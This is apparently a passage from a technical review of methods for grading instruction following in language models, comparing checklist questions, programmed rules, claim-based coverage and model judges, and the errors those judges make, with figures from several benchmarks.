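The main alternatives to coverage also divide an instruction into small parts, but they check meaning as well as wording. *INFOBENCH* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) uses 2,250 yes-or-no questions for 500 instructions, all written or checked by experts.

One instruction asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, each starting with "CUSTOMER" and a number, followed by a two-sentence summary. It has eight questions, including whether there are exactly ten reviews and whether the summary captures the overall sentiment. A single review that runs to two sentences is enough for a "no" on sentence length. The final score is the number of "yes" answers divided by the number of questions in the whole benchmark:

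score = total "yes" answers / total questions

An instruction with eight questions therefore counts for more than one with three. If one response gets three out of three on its instruction and another gets six out of eight, the combined score is 9/11, or 0.82. Averaging the two instructions equally would give 0.88.

Three experts graded responses from five models to 50 of the instructions, first with an overall score from 1 to 5 and then by answering the questions. Qin and colleagues measured how well the experts agreed on which of two responses was better, using a kappa statistic, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa rose from 0.284 with overall scores to 0.532 with the narrower questions, which is still only moderate agreement.

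GPT-4's answers to the same questions matched the majority of the experts 89% of the time, compared with 84% for paid online workers. GPT-4 did less well at comparing responses. It agreed with the experts on 59% of pairs and reached the opposite verdict on 3%. In the other 38%, one chose a winner and the other called a tie.

For the earthquake article, a suitable question would be whether the response gives 06:53 as the time of the earthquake. A judge could answer "yes" for a response that says "6:53 a.m." and "no" for one that gives 06:53 as the time of the news report. The test builder still has to supply the correct time or give the judge the article.

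### Programs for some conditions and judges for others

Model judges are weaker at counting and at finding exact strings. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, therefore combine a judge with programmed rules. Their benchmark, ComplexBench, also starts from yes-or-no questions, and grading has four steps:

1. If a rule can answer the question, a model extracts the relevant part of the response, such as the summary without the introduction.
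2. The program applies the rule to that part. For a keyword condition, it looks for the keyword.
3. If no rule can answer the question, a model judge reads the response and answers it.
4. If the answer to one question is "no", every question that depends on it also becomes "no". In a request for several tasks in order, failing an early task can cost the response credit for the later ones.

The extraction step addresses one weakness of coverage, since a keyword in an introduction no longer counts toward the summary. However, a model can extract the wrong part of the response.

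People answered the same questions for 200 instructions. The table shows how often each method agreed with them. The last column is for a judge that scores the whole response from 1 to 10, with any score above 5 counting as a "yes" to every question.

| Type of question | Rules and judge | Judge alone | One overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule can answer it | 95.4% | 82.0% | 62.0% |
| Open-ended | 86.3% | 86.3% | 77.8% |

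Rules could answer only 17% of the questions, so adding them raised overall agreement by just two percentage points, to 87.8%. A benchmark made up mostly of keyword conditions would benefit more. When people compared two whole responses, with ties allowed, the combined method agreed with them 61.4% of the time, so a method that answers small questions accurately may still differ from people on which response is better overall.

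*VerIF* divides the work in a similar way, with code for length, format and keywords and a reasoning model for everything else. Its authors tested the idea on pairs of responses, where the grader had to pick the one that followed the instruction better. (The test set is called IFBench, but it is different from Pyatkin and colleagues' benchmark of that name.)

| Method | Worse response broke a length, format or keyword condition | Worse response broke a style or content condition | All pairs |
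|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 60.6% | 13.2% | 48.6% |
| QwQ-32B as judge | 31.5% | 48.1% | 37.4% |
| Both | 61.3% | 48.1% | 58.1% |

Picking at random would be right half the time, so the lowest figures probably count ties as errors. The judge did particularly badly on keywords and length.

The researchers also used the combination as a training reward. One model's score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 7.9 to 22.0, while another's fell from 16.6 to 15.5. Neither model showed the large drop that Pyatkin and colleagues saw after training on checks alone, but the two studies started from different models.

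### Checking statements instead of phrases

Retrieval researchers often grade long answers with nuggets, which are short statements of fact that a good answer should include. A nugget for the earthquake article might be "The earthquake had a magnitude of 4.3". A person or model decides whether the response expresses that statement in any wording. The calculation resembles phrase coverage, but it counts claims instead of strings.

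Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseRAG*, apply a version of this to company assistants that answer questions from retrieved documents. A model first extracts core claims and supplementary claims from the documents, then checks which of them appear in the response. Core claims carry 70% of the weight:

answer coverage = 0.7 × (core claims found / all core claims) + 0.3 × (supplementary claims found / all supplementary claims)

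The following paraphrase of the earthquake article is accurate:

A magnitude 4.3 earthquake shook Haicheng, Liaoning, at 6:53 a.m. on 14 November 2008, starting ten kilometers underground.

The paraphrase contains only one of the six phrases from the earlier example, "4.3", so its phrase coverage is 0.17. The table compares the paraphrase with two of the earlier responses. It assumes that the judge makes no mistakes and that, for grading by statements, the time, date, magnitude and city are core claims and the province and depth are supplementary.

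| Response | Phrase coverage | Core claims | Supplementary claims | Answer coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate paraphrase | 0.17 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 1 |
| Record with magnitude and depth swapped | 1 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 0.68 |
| Denial that the earthquake happened | 1 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 0 |

Phrase matching ranks the accurate response last, while statement matching ranks it first. The example is extreme because the paraphrase changes almost every phrase, which models rarely do when given the article.

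Statement coverage still measures only recall, so inventing a fact does not lower the score. Miao and colleagues therefore also report faithfulness, the share of the claims in a response that the documents support. When many of the retrieved documents were irrelevant, Qwen3-30B-Instruct and GLM-4.5 had similar answer coverage, at 65.6% and 64.3%. Their faithfulness differed much more, at 63.9% and 76.6%.

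The judge model agreed with human labels on 88% of 150 samples, with a kappa of 0.77. Human experts had a kappa of 0.85 with one another. The judge model was also used for other tasks, such as checking whether a response recognized conflicting documents, so these figures don't measure how accurately it matched claims. *The Great Nugget Recall* tested matching directly and found lower agreement, 71% to 76%.

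### Where model judges go wrong

Judges can be too lenient, and they become more so as the number of conditions grows. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) gave models writing tasks with up to ten of IFEval's conditions, including keywords, length and punctuation. A response passed only if it met every condition. They compared a program's verdicts with those of GPT-4o, which received no example judgments.

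| Conditions | Passed by the program | Passed by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.4% | 81.5% |
| 10 | 21.3% | 65.7% |

Small errors on individual conditions could produce these gaps. If the conditions were independent, the program's results would imply that models met about 86% of them when there were ten, and GPT-4o's results would imply 96%. GPT-4o would then have caught at most three in ten of the failures. It is an old model, and newer judges probably count better. Some can also write and run code to check a condition, but that amounts to using a program.

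The right words can mislead a judge too. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi et al., 2024) asked models whether short passages were relevant to a search query. Some of the models agreed with people about as often as people agree with one another. But many tended to label a passage relevant if it contained the query words, even when the researchers had inserted those words into random or unrelated text.

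Coverage has the same weakness, and an overall agreement figure can hide it because few ordinary passages contain planted words. It doesn't affect every judge equally. In *Illusions of Relevance* (2025), inserting query words had little or no effect on the two judges tested.

Judges may also disagree with one another about whether an answer is correct. Baxi (2025), in *Separating Constraint Compliance from Semantic Accuracy*, had models explain concepts such as photosynthesis and recursion in exactly 35 words. Three model judges scored each response separately for meeting the word count and for accuracy. Agreement among the judges (kappa) was 0.90 for word count but only 0.25 for accuracy.

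The two scores had a correlation of only 0.193, and Baxi concludes that following a constraint and getting the content right are separate abilities. That is plausible, but the study is weak evidence for it. When judges disagree this much about accuracy, their scores contain a lot of noise, which pushes the correlation toward zero. Every model also averaged between 8 and 9 out of 10 for accuracy, which left little variation to correlate. No humans graded the responses, and the paper gives inconsistent counts of its experiments and different lists of models. Required facts also differ from word limits, because including the correct date, for example, is part of being accurate.

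Scoring the two separately is still sensible, since an average would hide which one was low.

### Choosing a method for each kind of phrase

The best method depends mostly on whether the phrase itself is what the user wants or only a sign of it.

| Required phrase | Example | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| Text that the user specified exactly | "#beachdog" in a caption | A program that looks for the exact string |
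| Field label in structured data | "magnitude" in a JSON record | A program that reads the record and compares the field's value with the correct one |
| Function name in a plan | "calculateArea" | A program that reads the chosen command and its inputs |
| Fact from the input, in ordinary prose | "06:53" in a summary | A judge that checks the full statement |
| Answer that a reader has to infer | Whether the earthquake struck before seven | A judge with the correct answer |

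Most task-prescribed phrases belong in the first three rows. ComplexBench and *VerIF* both found that a judge makes more mistakes there than a program. A test builder who also cares how good the caption is needs a separate judgment of the whole response, such as the intent check in *IFDecorator*.

Input-dependent phrases more often need a judge, because the wording can vary and the relation between facts matters. A program could still handle the simplest cases, such as an exact table entry. For the others, CELLO's existing lists would be a good starting point, since an annotator could turn "06:53" into "The earthquake struck at 06:53" in a few seconds.

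A model judge would be affordable. Qin and colleagues spent $19.40 to have GPT-4 grade 250 responses and estimated that three experts would cost $1,416. At those rates, grading all 17,782 responses in CELLO's original study would cost about $1,400 with the model and $100,000 with the experts. A sensible compromise would be to have people check a few hundred of the model's verdicts, including some on wrong responses to which the required phrases have been added.
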